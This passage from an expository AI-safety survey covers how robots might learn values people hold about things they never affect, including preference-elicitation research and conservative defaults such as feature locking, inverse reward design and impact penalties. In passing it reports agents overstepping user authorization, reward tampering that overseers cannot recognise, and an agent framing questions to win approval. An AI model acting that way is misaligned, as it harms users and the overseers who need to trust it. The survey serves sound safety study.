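All this assumes that her answers come from the same weights that would guide her if she could reach the valve. The robot can check this for the vase by comparing what she says with what she does, but for the valve it can only rely on how well people answer such questions in general.

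### Rating behaviour that nobody has performed

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into an algorithm called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). The algorithm starts with a model of how the environment responds to actions, fitted to recorded behaviour. It uses this model as a simulator to search for action sequences whose trajectories are worth asking a user about. The user rates the simulated trajectories, a neural network learns to predict the ratings, and the search repeats with the improved network. The agent acts in the real environment only after this training.

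ReQueST searches for four kinds of trajectory: those whose predicted reward is most uncertain, those with very high predicted reward, those with very low predicted reward, and those unlike anything the user has rated so far. Searching for high predicted rewards helps catch mistakes. If the network wrongly gives a high reward to driving across the grass, the search will find a trajectory that does this, and the user can correct the error before any real car goes there.

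In tests on a two-dimensional navigation task and a car-racing game, ReQueST learned to detect unsafe states and outperformed earlier methods of learning a reward model. But the users were simulated by a program that computed ratings from the true reward, so the tests did not cover people who are unsure what they want.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise with real people. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours steering an agent around a simulated arena with apples to collect and, in one version, edges to fall off. A model learned from their movements to generate short videos of things the agent might do. One contractor then spent ten hours watching these videos and drawing a curve between −1 and 1 for each to show how good each moment was.

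The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent learned to eat all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them mistakes the contractors made while exploring. Removing those mistakes from the data did not significantly change how safe the finished agent was, so people can teach an agent to avoid a fall that does not appear in its simulator's data.

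This is good evidence that ratings of imagined behaviour can train an agent, but much weaker evidence about whether people know what they want, because Rahtz and colleagues told the contractors how to rate. The contractors were instructed to draw rising rewards as the agent approached an apple and negative ones when it came close to an edge. They were reporting someone else's values, so they had no reason to be unsure about what those values were.

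The simulator also has to show the right thing. Rahtz and colleagues note that their method relies to some extent on states that are nearly unsafe, such as standing close to an edge. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost at once, so they suggest practising with plastic cups and hoping that the model generalizes. Alice's valve has no harmless substitute like the plastic cup, and recordings of her kitchen don't show what happens when someone turns it. To ask her a sensible question, the robot would need a description of the consequences from another source, such as a manual or a gas engineer.

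### Value that leaves no trace in purchases

Economists faced the same gap when they tried to put a value on nature. They usually infer people's preferences from their purchases, but nobody buys the survival of a remote canyon. In *Conservation Reconsidered* (1967), John Krutilla argued that people may value such a place merely because it exists, including some who would be appalled at the prospect of going there.

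Karl-Göran Mäler worked out in 1974 when purchases reveal the value of something that nobody sells. Suppose a lake matters only to people who fish in it. If trips became so expensive that nobody went, cleaning the lake would be worth nothing to anyone. Mäler's condition, weak complementarity, requires that people don't care about the quality of an environmental good when they buy none of some related good.

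Let $e(p,q)$ be the least a person must spend to stay at a given level of well-being when trips cost $p$ and the lake's quality is $q$. Let $x(p,q)$ be the number of trips they take at that level, and let $p^*$ be a price at which they take none. The value to them of raising the quality from $q_0$ to $q_1$ is then

$$e(p,q_0)-e(p,q_1)=\int_p^{p^*}\big[x(\rho,q_1)-x(\rho,q_0)\big]\,d\rho+\big[e(p^*,q_0)-e(p^*,q_1)\big].$$

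The integral is the area between two demand curves, which economists can estimate from records of trips. The last bracket is what the person would pay for a cleaner lake even if they never went there. Weak complementarity assumes this amount is zero. If the person values the lake's existence, it isn't zero, and economists can't estimate it from records of trips.

The rain outside Alice's windows is a similar case. Weak complementarity means assuming that she cares about rain only because of its connection to things like windows.

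Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, reach a similar result with a model of demand. A good that people value but don't use has no price, and everyone gets the same amount of it, so there is no variation to estimate demand from. They mention a proposal to look at indirect uses, such as reading magazines about wildlife or watching documentaries. A robot could likewise check whether Alice reads about gas explosions. Her reading is within her reach, so it could be evidence, although people also read about things just because they find them interesting.

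### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The more common solution is a contingent valuation survey, in which researchers describe a change, such as a programme to protect an estuary, and ask people what they would pay for it. The method became important in court after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, because American law was beginning to let governments claim damages for losses to people who would never visit the coast.

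Exxon hired Desvousges and colleagues to study whether such surveys are accurate. They asked shoppers at two malls near Atlanta how much they would pay for covers on waste-oil ponds, where migrating waterfowl land and die. One group read that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, a second group read 20,000, and a third read 200,000.

| Birds saved each year | Mean answer | Median answer | Mean per bird |
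|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

A robot that used these answers to set a reward weight for each bird would get a weight about 90 times higher from the first group than from the last. If saving a bird cost each person one cent, the robot would save birds under the first weight and let them die under the last. The answers are a much better basis for a yes-or-no fragility label. Most people in all three groups offered some money, so they apparently minded the deaths but were confused about how much they minded.

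Richard Carson, a practitioner of the method, disputes how much the bird study shows. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, Carson (1997) points out that the questionnaires also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. Someone who paid attention to the percentages would have seen three small effects. When Carson left out the most extreme answers, he found a significant relationship between the percentage saved and the amount offered. But the relationship was weak. Saving 2% of the population added about $17 to a base of $47, and the trimmed averages still didn't rise steadily with the number of birds.

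Another team gave the same questionnaire to 87 people and had them think aloud as they answered. The averages were $84, $62 and $122. When Carson removed the two highest answers, they became $54, $62 and $88, which is at least the right order. He chose to remove them after seeing the data, so this should not count for much, but it does show how easily a few people can shift the averages in a small survey. Carson also lists more than 30 comparisons between independent samples, although two prominent critics had claimed that hardly any existed. He accepts that badly designed surveys can produce insensitivity.

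One of his explanations would apply directly to a robot's questions. Suppose a habitat shelters five endangered species, and researchers survey people about buying it to protect two of them. Respondents may reason that buying the habitat will protect all five, and answer as if the question were about them all. Similarly, if the robot asks Alice about turning the valve for one minute, she may assume that someone who has opened the panel will turn it for longer, and answer about that instead.

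#### The panel's conditions

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration asked a panel led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether these surveys were reliable enough for assessing damages. In 1993, the panel gave a qualified yes. It strongly recommended framing the question as a vote on a programme with a stated cost. It also required a scope test, in which separate samples are told about different amounts of the good, and the survey passes only if their answers differ. According to Desvousges, the bird study helped bring about that requirement.

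A robot could run a scope test too, but it would need many people, because if it asks Alice about one hour without gas and then about ten, she will probably give a higher figure for ten even if she made up the first. Daniel Kahneman argued that researchers had missed the problem because they had varied the amount within one interview. But Kevin Boyle, who worked on the bird study, notes in a later foreword to it that people in shops see the alternatives side by side. Asking them to value one amount alone may therefore be a stricter test than any they face in a market. Both points seem right. Comparisons probably help Alice give useful answers, but they make her consistency less informative.

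#### Words and money

People also tend to say they would pay more than they actually do. Boyle's foreword cites a review of 28 studies comparing hypothetical payments with real ones, which found a median overestimate of 35%. Researchers can reduce the bias by reminding people of their budgets, warning them about it beforehand, or asking how certain they are.

Survey answers can be compared with real payments only where people can actually pay. Two of the early tests sold deer-hunting permits and strawberries, to buyers who probably had some idea what these were worth to them. Boyle writes that such tests cannot tell us how accurate a survey about national water quality is, because nobody has experience of buying water quality. The correction factor of 1.35 comes from goods within people's reach, so a robot that divided Alice's answers about the valve by it would again be extrapolating from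 familiar features to unfamiliar ones.

The OECD describes contingent valuation as still controversial among economists after thousands of studies, and reports that Jerry Hausman, one of the method's longest-standing critics, called it "hopeless" in 2012.

### Whether there is an answer to find

In 1991, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff titled an article on this subject *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* A question can bring out a view Alice already has about the valve, perhaps with some error, but if she has none, she has to make one up while the robot waits. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012) hold that people can't know what they want in every possible situation, so they have to construct specific preferences from more basic values.

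Some of the evidence comes from preference reversals, which Slovic's *The construction of preference* describes as a challenge to theories of rational choice. For example, people may choose a good chance of a small prize over a small chance of a large one, yet put a higher price on the second. Asking people to choose and asking them to name a price are both sensible ways to find out which they prefer, but the answers conflict.

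Desvousges and colleagues found this kind of effect in a companion study on oil spills. When they asked people to name the most they would pay for better protection, only 3% named $1,000 or more. When they asked others from the same malls whether they would pay a stated sum, 34% of those offered $1,000 agreed. Some may have agreed because they found it awkward to say no. Whatever the reason, a robot that had answers to only one version of the question would not know that the other gives a very different result.

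If Alice's views are settled, the robot can treat each answer as her true weight plus some noise, and asking more often will average the noise away. It can store the label and trust it until something changes. If she constructs her answer, part of the error comes from the wording and stays the same each time. Write $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the noise and $b$ for the effect of the wording. The average squared error after $n$ independent answers to the same question is

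$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With $\sigma=2$ and $b=3$, a hundred answers reduce this from 13 to about 9, and no number of answers will bring it below 9. Asking in several ways would help more, because the spread between wordings gives the robot some idea of $b$. The label should then record the wording and what Alice knew when she answered.

If she has no underlying view at all, even $b$ is undefined, because there is no true weight for the wording to distort. This would undermine the model of Zhang and colleagues, which assumes that the user has a settled view on every feature. The robot could also shape her answer by how it asks. *Measuring Labile Values* lists ways in which a person asking questions can do this, from random error to unduly extreme judgements. A robot that benefits from being allowed to turn the valve would have a reason to choose whichever wording gets a yes.

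Constructed answers are not arbitrary, however. Alice may have no opinion about valves but firm opinions about being alive and about leaving her neighbours without heating. The robot could tell her what turning the valve would do, and she could judge the consequences. *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* tested a similar procedure in West Germany, combining experts' factual assessments with ordinary people's values to compare long-term energy policies. Participants' intuitive judgements often conflicted with what a formal model calculated from their stated values, but the participants were eager to resolve these conflicts and did so.

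This approach takes much longer than a yes-or-no question, and agreement at the end doesn't prove that the participants held those views all along. It may still be the best available method for features outside people's experience. *In Search of Value Literacy* reports that stories and images helped people express a broader range of environmental values, particularly moral ones, than direct questions about payment did. A robot that asks only for numbers may never learn that Alice thinks it would be wrong to touch a valve that serves the whole street.

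### Effects that people can't understand

Sometimes people can't judge an effect even when they see it. In another of Rahtz and colleagues' environments, the distance between two red blocks determined the agent's reward. A standard agent learned to push the blocks apart and mostly ignored the apples. The contractor rated touching the blocks poorly, but only because the instructions said to. Anyone who watched the same video without being told what the blocks did would have seen a robot nudge a block, which looks harmless.

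In the slope formula, Alice's answer depends on the difference she perceives between two outcomes, $\hat F_i(A)-\hat F_i(B)$, not on the real difference. If the outcomes look the same to her, the perceived difference is zero and her answer gives no information about $\theta_i$, just as her behaviour gave none. If she misreads the description and mistakes the dangerous outcome for the safe one, the sign flips and the robot learns the opposite of what she wants. The failure is easy to overlook because she still gives an answer in both cases.

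ReQueST searches for unusual trajectories, so it may produce confusing questions by design. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that these trajectories can be hard to interpret. Rahtz and colleagues assume that people can recognize unsafe states, or at least a wider set of states around them. They think this assumption is reasonable for current tasks but may be too strong for future systems, which might tamper with their reward in ways that are harmful precisely because nobody can recognize them.

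One proposed remedy is scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge behaviour that is too complex to judge alone. An assistant could tell Alice that a certain sequence of pressure changes would put out her neighbours' pilot lights, a consequence she can easily understand. But her label is only as reliable as the assistant's explanation. If the assistant's model of the gas network leaves out the pilot lights, Alice will approve the plan without knowing that it would put them out.

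### What people have already written

A robot may not need to ask Alice if enough other people have already answered. People write about asteroids, the oxygen in the air and the death of the sun, although few of them can affect any of these. From a language model trained on large amounts of such text, a robot could learn that people want to keep breathing, which RLSP could not infer from the state of the world.

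The proof that behaviour is uninformative doesn't apply here, because what people write about the air doesn't depend on their power over it. In this respect text is like a very large survey that nobody planned, and it has some of the same weaknesses. People may exaggerate because they risk little by doing so. They write about what has caught their attention, which includes gas explosions but probably not the valve behind Alice's panel. A model trained on what people say about birds may have learned to give 2,000 deaths the same weight as 200,000.

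Texts also describe people in general. A model could reasonably infer that Alice objects to gas leaks, but not that her neighbour depends on a gas heater for his health, unless someone supplies that fact. Its labels are therefore better used to set the robot's prior, which would otherwise be centred on zero, than to replace Alice's answers. For effects that nobody has written about, the model has to extrapolate from familiar ones, and the results may be unreliable.

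Researchers have begun to test related abilities. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes R-Judge, a 2024 benchmark that tests whether a model recognizes the risk in a record of an agent's actions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests how models act themselves. It gave 11 leading language models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and recorded every action that went beyond what the user had authorized, such as writing to the wrong recipient. Models took such actions in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 38.8% for tasks with ambiguous instructions and averaged 8.4% across the other kinds. Among models that completed similar shares of the tasks, the rates differed by a factor of up to 4.7.

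Neither benchmark compares a model's predictions with the objections of the people affected. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a fixed rule decides whether an action was authorized, and a model that breaks the rule may have known that the user would object. The tasks also involve things that office workers handle every day. A more direct test would ask a large sample of people about effects that no person could cause, and compare their answers with a model's predictions. It should also vary the wording and the size of the effect, since a model could match people's answers closely and reproduce the mistake about the birds.

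The high rate for ambiguous instructions is a bad sign for the valve, where Alice's wishes are at least as unclear. An agent that recognized the ambiguity could stop and ask, but agents don't seem to learn this easily. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, none of the trained agents learned to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant.

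## Treating unlabelled features as off limits

If designers can't rely on an agent to ask when it is unsure, they can build it to leave alone any feature nobody has told it about. When evidence about a feature is missing, the agent then misses a shortcut but leaves the feature unchanged. This default can take several forms, which need different information and fail in different circumstances.

### Locking every unknown feature

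Zhang and colleagues build the default into the calculation that produces the robot's plan. The calculation is a linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum while keeping other weighted sums within limits. Its variables $x(s,a)$ count how often, on average, the robot will take action $a$ in state $s$, with later occasions counting for less if the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. The program maximizes

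$$\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a),$$

and a constraint for every state $s'$ keeps the counts consistent with how the world works:

$$\sum_{a'}x(s',a')=\delta(s',s_0)+\gamma\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,\mathcal T(s'\mid s,a).$$

Here $\delta(s',s_0)$ is 1 if $s'$ is the starting state and 0 otherwise, so the robot can act in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. The default adds the constraint $x(s,a)=0$ for every action in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value. A faster route can't make up for changing such a feature, because the constraint rules out the change regardless of reward.

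Treating unlabelled features as off limits protects Alice's gas valve because the robot has no information about it, which is also why RLSP endangered it. With the long arm from the earlier example, the robot could reach the switch in six steps by turning the valve, but it takes the nine-step route that changes nothing.

The robot fares worse in the gridworld with the carpet and the boxes, where it has no safe way to reach the switch if every unknown feature is locked. There are only four dominating policies. The quickest dirties the carpet, and the other three all open door $d_2$, two of them after moving a box. The robot could take the slow walk around the boxes if the user freed only $d_2$, or the quickest route if the user freed only the carpet. Freeing only the two boxes wouldn't help, because the robot would still have to get through $d_2$. Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments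 on a different grid with ten carpets, and kept the left column and the top row clear so that the robot would always have at least one safe path.

A safe plan can also disappear for reasons that have little to do with the task. Suppose the position of a toy train is an unknown feature. The train moves whatever the robot does, so every plan visits forbidden states, even standing still. Or suppose that on any route to the switch, the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of slipping and breaking a vase. The constraint requires that the robot never visit a state with a broken vase, so it rules out all those routes. To avoid these problems, the designers would have to count only the changes the robot causes and accept some small probability of harm. But they can't choose that probability sensibly without knowing how bad the harm would be.

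The constraint also applies at every moment, so the robot may not open $d_2$ even if it later closes the door. Zhang and colleagues suggest a further category, revertible features, which the robot may change as long as it restores them by the end.

This relies on a complete and correct model of what each action changes. A robot that mistakes the valve for a light switch could turn it without breaking any constraint in the program. The program also takes too long to solve for large environments, and Zhang and colleagues warn that faster approximate methods may lose the safety guarantee.

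### Doubting the stated reward

Many designers write a reward but no list of permissions. If the reward doesn't mention lava, a robot that takes it literally will treat lava as harmless. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, and only for the environments she had in mind when she wrote it.

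Let $\tilde w$ be the weights she wrote down and $w^*$ the weights that describe what she really wants. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the feature totals that a robot following $\tilde w$ would produce, on average, in the design environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she chooses $\tilde w$ with probability

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big),$$

where $\beta$ measures how good she is at designing rewards. If the design environment contains no lava, the lava total in $\tilde\phi$ is zero for every reward she could have written. The true weight of lava is then multiplied by zero and drops out, just as the valve's weight dropped out of Alice's behaviour, and the posterior for it equals the prior.

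RLSP gets this far too, but then reports the single most probable weight, which is zero. Inverse reward design keeps the whole posterior, draws samples $w_i$ from it and looks for the trajectory $\xi$ that does best under the worst sample:

$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\min_i\,w_i^{\top}\phi(\xi).$$

The earlier robot turned the valve to save 1, although its belief about how much Alice would value this had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. If it drew ten samples from that belief and planned for the worst, the lowest value would typically be about −7.7, and the robot would leave the valve alone. With a hundred samples, the lowest would typically be about −12.5. Drawing more samples therefore makes the robot more cautious, although it has learned nothing more about Alice.

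Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose the valve is open, and the designers code an open valve as 1 and a closed one as 0. The worst of the hundred samples now gives the open valve −12.5 and the closed valve 0, so a cautious robot would shut off the gas. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by measuring each trajectory against a reference, such as the initial state, so that leaving things as they are scores zero under every sample. In a preliminary comparison, the average features from the design environment worked best as the reference. They attribute this to the similarity between the design and test maps, and expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

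#### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld called Lavaland, where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The design maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps had a similar mix, but 5% of their squares were lava. The researchers measured how often the robot entered a lava square.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, including lava. A robot that took the written reward literally might drive across the lava. The robot using inverse reward design accounted for the fact that any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour on the design maps, and it reliably avoided the lava. In a variant, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during design. On the test maps, one sensor classified some lava squares as the target while the other classified them as grass,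 and the robot headed for squares that both classified as the target.

A harder version removed the indicators. Each square gave the robot 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain, and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares. The robot using inverse reward design still avoided lava much more often than one that followed the fitted reward literally. Both robots did worse when the designer's reward depended on the output of a terrain classifier. The literal robot went wrong because the classifier had a fair chance of mistaking at least one lava square for the target. The other robot had a harder inference to make, because it had to find a weighted sum of the raw readings that explained behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, and also work out how far to doubt that sum.

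Worst-case planning also worked much better when it took the worst sample separately at each step instead of once for the whole trajectory. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because a single sample for the whole trajectory would have to contain the worst case for every kind of terrain.

These tests resemble the valve problem, since the designer gave no information about lava and the robot avoided it. But the robot has to know which environments she had in mind. If it wrongly believes that her design maps included lava, it will conclude from her failure to penalize lava that she doesn't mind it. A robot that overestimates what Alice could have done makes a similar mistake. The method also assumes that the designer has a true reward, which *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) says she knows implicitly. This assumption seems fair for lava but doubtful for effects that nobody has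 experienced. The robot also avoids unfamiliar things whether they are good or bad, so it would steer around a giant pot of gold.

### Pessimism with a mentor

An agent can also be pessimistic about how the world will respond to its actions. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give their agent a prior over a large set of world models and assume that one of them is true. At each step, the agent ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover a fraction $\beta$ of its belief. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models. It can also let a mentor, who may be a person or a policy that the designers know to be safe, choose the next action. The agent is more likely to defer the better the mentor's prospects look compared with its own worst case, and it always defers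 when its worst case is zero, the lowest possible value.

Their main safety result covers events that have never happened before. For an event $E$, the probability that the agent never brings it about for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true model $\mu$. The constant $c_E$ is the prior probability, relative to $\mu$, of a "doom model" that agrees with $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

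Let $E$ be the turning of the valve. During the thirty years in which nobody turned it, the doom model made exactly the same predictions as the true model, so those years can't count against the doom model. With $\beta$ close enough to 1, the agent always keeps considering the doom model, so the worst-case value of turning the valve is zero. The agent therefore does something else or defers to the mentor.

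The level of pessimism may have to be extreme. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001, keeping the probability of failure below 1% requires a $\beta$ of 0.9999999. At $\beta=0.95$, the bound is below zero, so it provides no guarantee.

The designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it, as long as a program could detect it from the agent's history and latest action, within limits on computing time and memory that the designers set. But the protection covers only the first occurrence. If the mentor once turns the valve as a test, the theorem no longer applies to "the valve turns", although it still applies to "the valve turns while the boiler is running" if that hasn't happened yet.

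Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. For example, if heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives a reward of ½ and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long this takes, and the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models.

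#### Imitation and novelty

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies pessimism to predictions of what a demonstrator would do. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the imitator takes the first with probability 0.4, takes the second with probability 0.3, and asks the remaining 30% of the time. In a toy example, the imitator recommended restaurants to three clients who would leave if they noticed that the recommendations no longer matched their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left.

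Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning while penalizing them for straying too far from a base model that imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty may do little in new situations. An ordinary Bayesian imitator that has never seen what people do in a situation can't rule out simple behaviours that no person would choose. If it gives such a behaviour a probability of one in a thousand, an agent can adopt it with certainty for a one-off penalty of about 10 bits, and the reward may well outweigh that. Their proof covers idealized imitators. They also fine-tuned a real language model, and its behaviour fitted the argument, though it was bad rather than catastrophic. They suggest replacing the base model with an imitator that asks for help, like the one in the restaurant example, but nobody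 yet knows how to build one at the scale of a language model.

#### Similar states and simpler pessimism

Where mistakes are permanent, a small risk at each step adds up. An agent that avoids disaster with probability 0.999 at every step has a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) therefore judges an agent by the product of these probabilities and lets it ask a mentor. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that must also earn reward. They prove that the amount by which such an agent's average reward falls short of the mentor's and the rate at which it asks for help can both fall towards zero, even if the agent never sees the same state twice.

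The proof assumes that what an agent learns in one state carries over to similar states, less reliably the less similar they are. The agent asks when a situation is unlike anything it has met, so somebody has to supply a good measure of similarity. If the measure puts the gas valve next to the kitchen tap, the agent may turn the valve without asking. Progress also slows sharply as the number of values needed to describe a state grows. Leaving constants aside, after a million steps the bound on the average shortfall is about 3% of its original size in one dimension, but 53% in ten.

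In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) propose a simpler way to make an agent pessimistic. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$, a large negative number. Once the agent has received good rewards for long enough, it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. It defers to a mentor whenever the predicted value of its best policy falls to −1 or below, and also at random times, so that it can learn from what the mentor does. Ebtekar and Cohen prove a tighter safety bound than Cohen and Hutter's and give a rate at which the agent catches up with the best of several mentors.

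Deferrals to a mentor decline slowly. Under the schedule in the proof, with a discount factor of 0.99, random deferrals alone would have a mentor choosing about 70% of actions around the millionth step and still about a quarter around the billionth.

A mentor who takes over Alice's robot controls its arm but has no more experience of the valve than Alice has. The mentor can usually manage despite this inexperience, because they need to know only one safe action and don't have to recognize every dangerous one. For the valve, that action is usually to leave it alone.

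### Penalties without labels

Impact penalties use no human evidence about particular features. One of them is relative reachability, which Shah and colleagues compared with RLSP and which penalizes an agent for cutting off states. Let $\rho(s_t,s)$ measure how easily the agent can get from its present state $s_t$ to state $s$, from 1 if it is already there down to 0 if it can never get there. Let $b_t$ be the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is

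$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s}\max\big(\rho(b_t,s)-\rho(s_t,s),\,0\big).$$

If a vase is either whole or broken, half of all states contain a whole vase. Breaking it makes those states permanently unreachable, so the penalty is close to ½. This protects the far-away vase that RLSP missed, and it would protect the oxygen in the air from a machine that could use it up permanently, without any information about what people want.

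The penalty protects the valve much less, because a robot that turns the valve can turn it back. Every state stays within reach, so the penalty is almost zero. If Alice's neighbour spends an hour without heating, that increases the penalty only if the robot's model includes some lasting effect of that hour.

Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues developed, looks at what an agent could achieve instead of which states it could reach. The designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, which may be random. The penalty for action $a$ is proportional to

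$$\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

where $Q_i$ is how well the agent could do at goal $i$ from then on and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. Breaking the vase makes the agent worse at every goal that needs a vase. Because of the absolute value, the penalty applies to gains as well as losses. It would therefore discourage the robot from taking the only key to the panel before somebody puts it away, whereas relative reachability would not.

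Both penalties also get in the way of changes that people want. Making an omelette puts every state with whole eggs out of reach, so under relative reachability the penalty is about as large as for breaking the vase. Doing both puts three quarters of all states out of reach, so once the eggs are broken, breaking the vase adds only another ¼ to the penalty. Suppose the reward is 5 for breakfast and 1 for a shortcut through the vase, and the penalty is applied once, at the end. If the designers multiply the penalty by a number between 4 and 10, the robot makes the omelette and spares the vase. Below 4 it breaks the vase as well, and above 10 it leaves both the eggs and the vase intact. To find this range, the designers must know which irreversible changes people want, which is the kind of information they hoped to do without. The same difficulty explains why, in Shah and colleagues' tests,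 relative reachability let the robot use up a battery on the toy train only when the penalty was small.

### Removing the motive

For some features, people mind deliberate interference more than change. Users' tastes will change anyway, for example, and a recommender that tried to hold them still would be a nuisance. The path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues lets such delicate state change but gives the agent no reason to change it. It scores an action $a$ by

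$$\mathcal U\big(a,\mathbf Z_{\bar a}\big),$$

the total reward the agent would get if it took $a$ while the delicate state $\mathbf Z$ developed as it would have under some default action $\bar a$. The designers can estimate that development by simulating a policy they trust, by forecasting how the state usually changes, or simply by holding it at its present value.

In one of their examples, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the shorter path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the person's position counts as delicate, the agent scores every plan as though the person were still on the path. Pushing then doesn't clear the way in its scoring, so the agent goes the long way round.

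This approach differs from locking in what happens after an accident. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that took a random action 10% of the time and so sometimes pushed the person in by mistake. When that happened, the path was already clear, and the agent took the short way. After the same accident, a robot under Zhang and colleagues' constraint would have no permitted plan, because the locked feature would already have changed.

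In the gridworld, the method protects the doors but not the carpet. The robot opens $d_2$ to get through, so it has no reason to open the door if it plans as though $d_2$ will stay shut. But it can cross the carpet just as quickly if it plans as though the carpet will stay clean, so it still crosses and dirties the carpet. The method would protect Alice's valve from a robot that would otherwise turn it to open a shortcut, but not from one that knocked it with an elbow on the way past.

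The recommender experiment simulated ten types of user and ten types of article. The systems earned a reward of 1 for every click, and users who clicked became more likely to return. Every ten steps, copies of the best-performing systems replaced the worst ones. This selection favoured systems that made their users more predictable, although nobody had designed them to do so.

Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as something the systems could freely influence. All three ways of estimating the natural course of preferences slowed the drift without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time. Simulating a default policy worked slightly better than the other two. Loyalty changed about as much as before, as they had intended.

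But preferences still drifted, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw, even articles picked at random. A good recommender shifts people's tastes faster than a random one, whatever its incentives, because it shows them the same topics more often. For unstable features like these, removing the incentive to change them reduces the harm but doesn't prevent it.

The method also requires a causal model of the environment, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear how to divide the real world into variables. Even with a good model, experiments alone can't establish the necessary effects beyond a single step, so the designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

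### Features missing from the model

Locking and inverse reward design also depend on which features someone has chosen to describe the world. The linear program forbids any state in which a locked or unknown feature has changed. If the valve isn't among the features, the kitchen with the gas on and the kitchen with the gas off are the same state, so no constraint can allow one and forbid the other. The designers therefore have to include the valve, though they don't have to know whether Alice minds it changing.

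In inverse reward design, the robot is uncertain about the weights on its features. If two squares have identical features, every sample from the posterior scores them the same, so planning for the worst sample can't favour either. The robot can sometimes manage without a dedicated feature for lava. In the harder version of Lavaland, lava produced unusual readings, and the robot could be uncertain about the reward for those. The classifier made this more difficult, because the designer's reward then depended on familiar kinds of terrain and not directly on the readings.

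Even when the readings differ, the robot may be unable to represent what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. Probably no weighted sum of the three colours comes close to the true reward, so even the worst reward the robot can represent may penalise lava too little. Alice's robot might have a camera that shows the panel clearly but a model that treats the panel as part of the wall. It could then respect every lock it has and still drill through the panel to put up a shelf.

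## Whether caution is the right default

All these designs make a robot hold back where it lacks evidence, and holding back has drawbacks. If nobody cares what happens to the gas valve, Alice's robot takes the long way round every day for no benefit. Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about when caution is worth such drawbacks, mostly in debates over wild land, pollution and new technology.

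### Waiting for a label

Suppose turning the valve would gain the robot 3. With probability 0.2 the valve is precious to somebody, and turning it does permanent damage worth 10. Turning it now is then worth

$$3-0.2\times 10=1,$$

so a robot that had to decide now or never would turn it. If the robot can instead wait for a reliable label, at a cost of $c$, and turn the valve only if that proves harmless, it can expect

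$$0.8\times 3-c=2.4-c.$$

Waiting is better whenever $c$ is below 1.4, even if the robot is indifferent to risk. In one case out of five, the label lets it avoid a net loss of 7, which is worth 1.4 on average.

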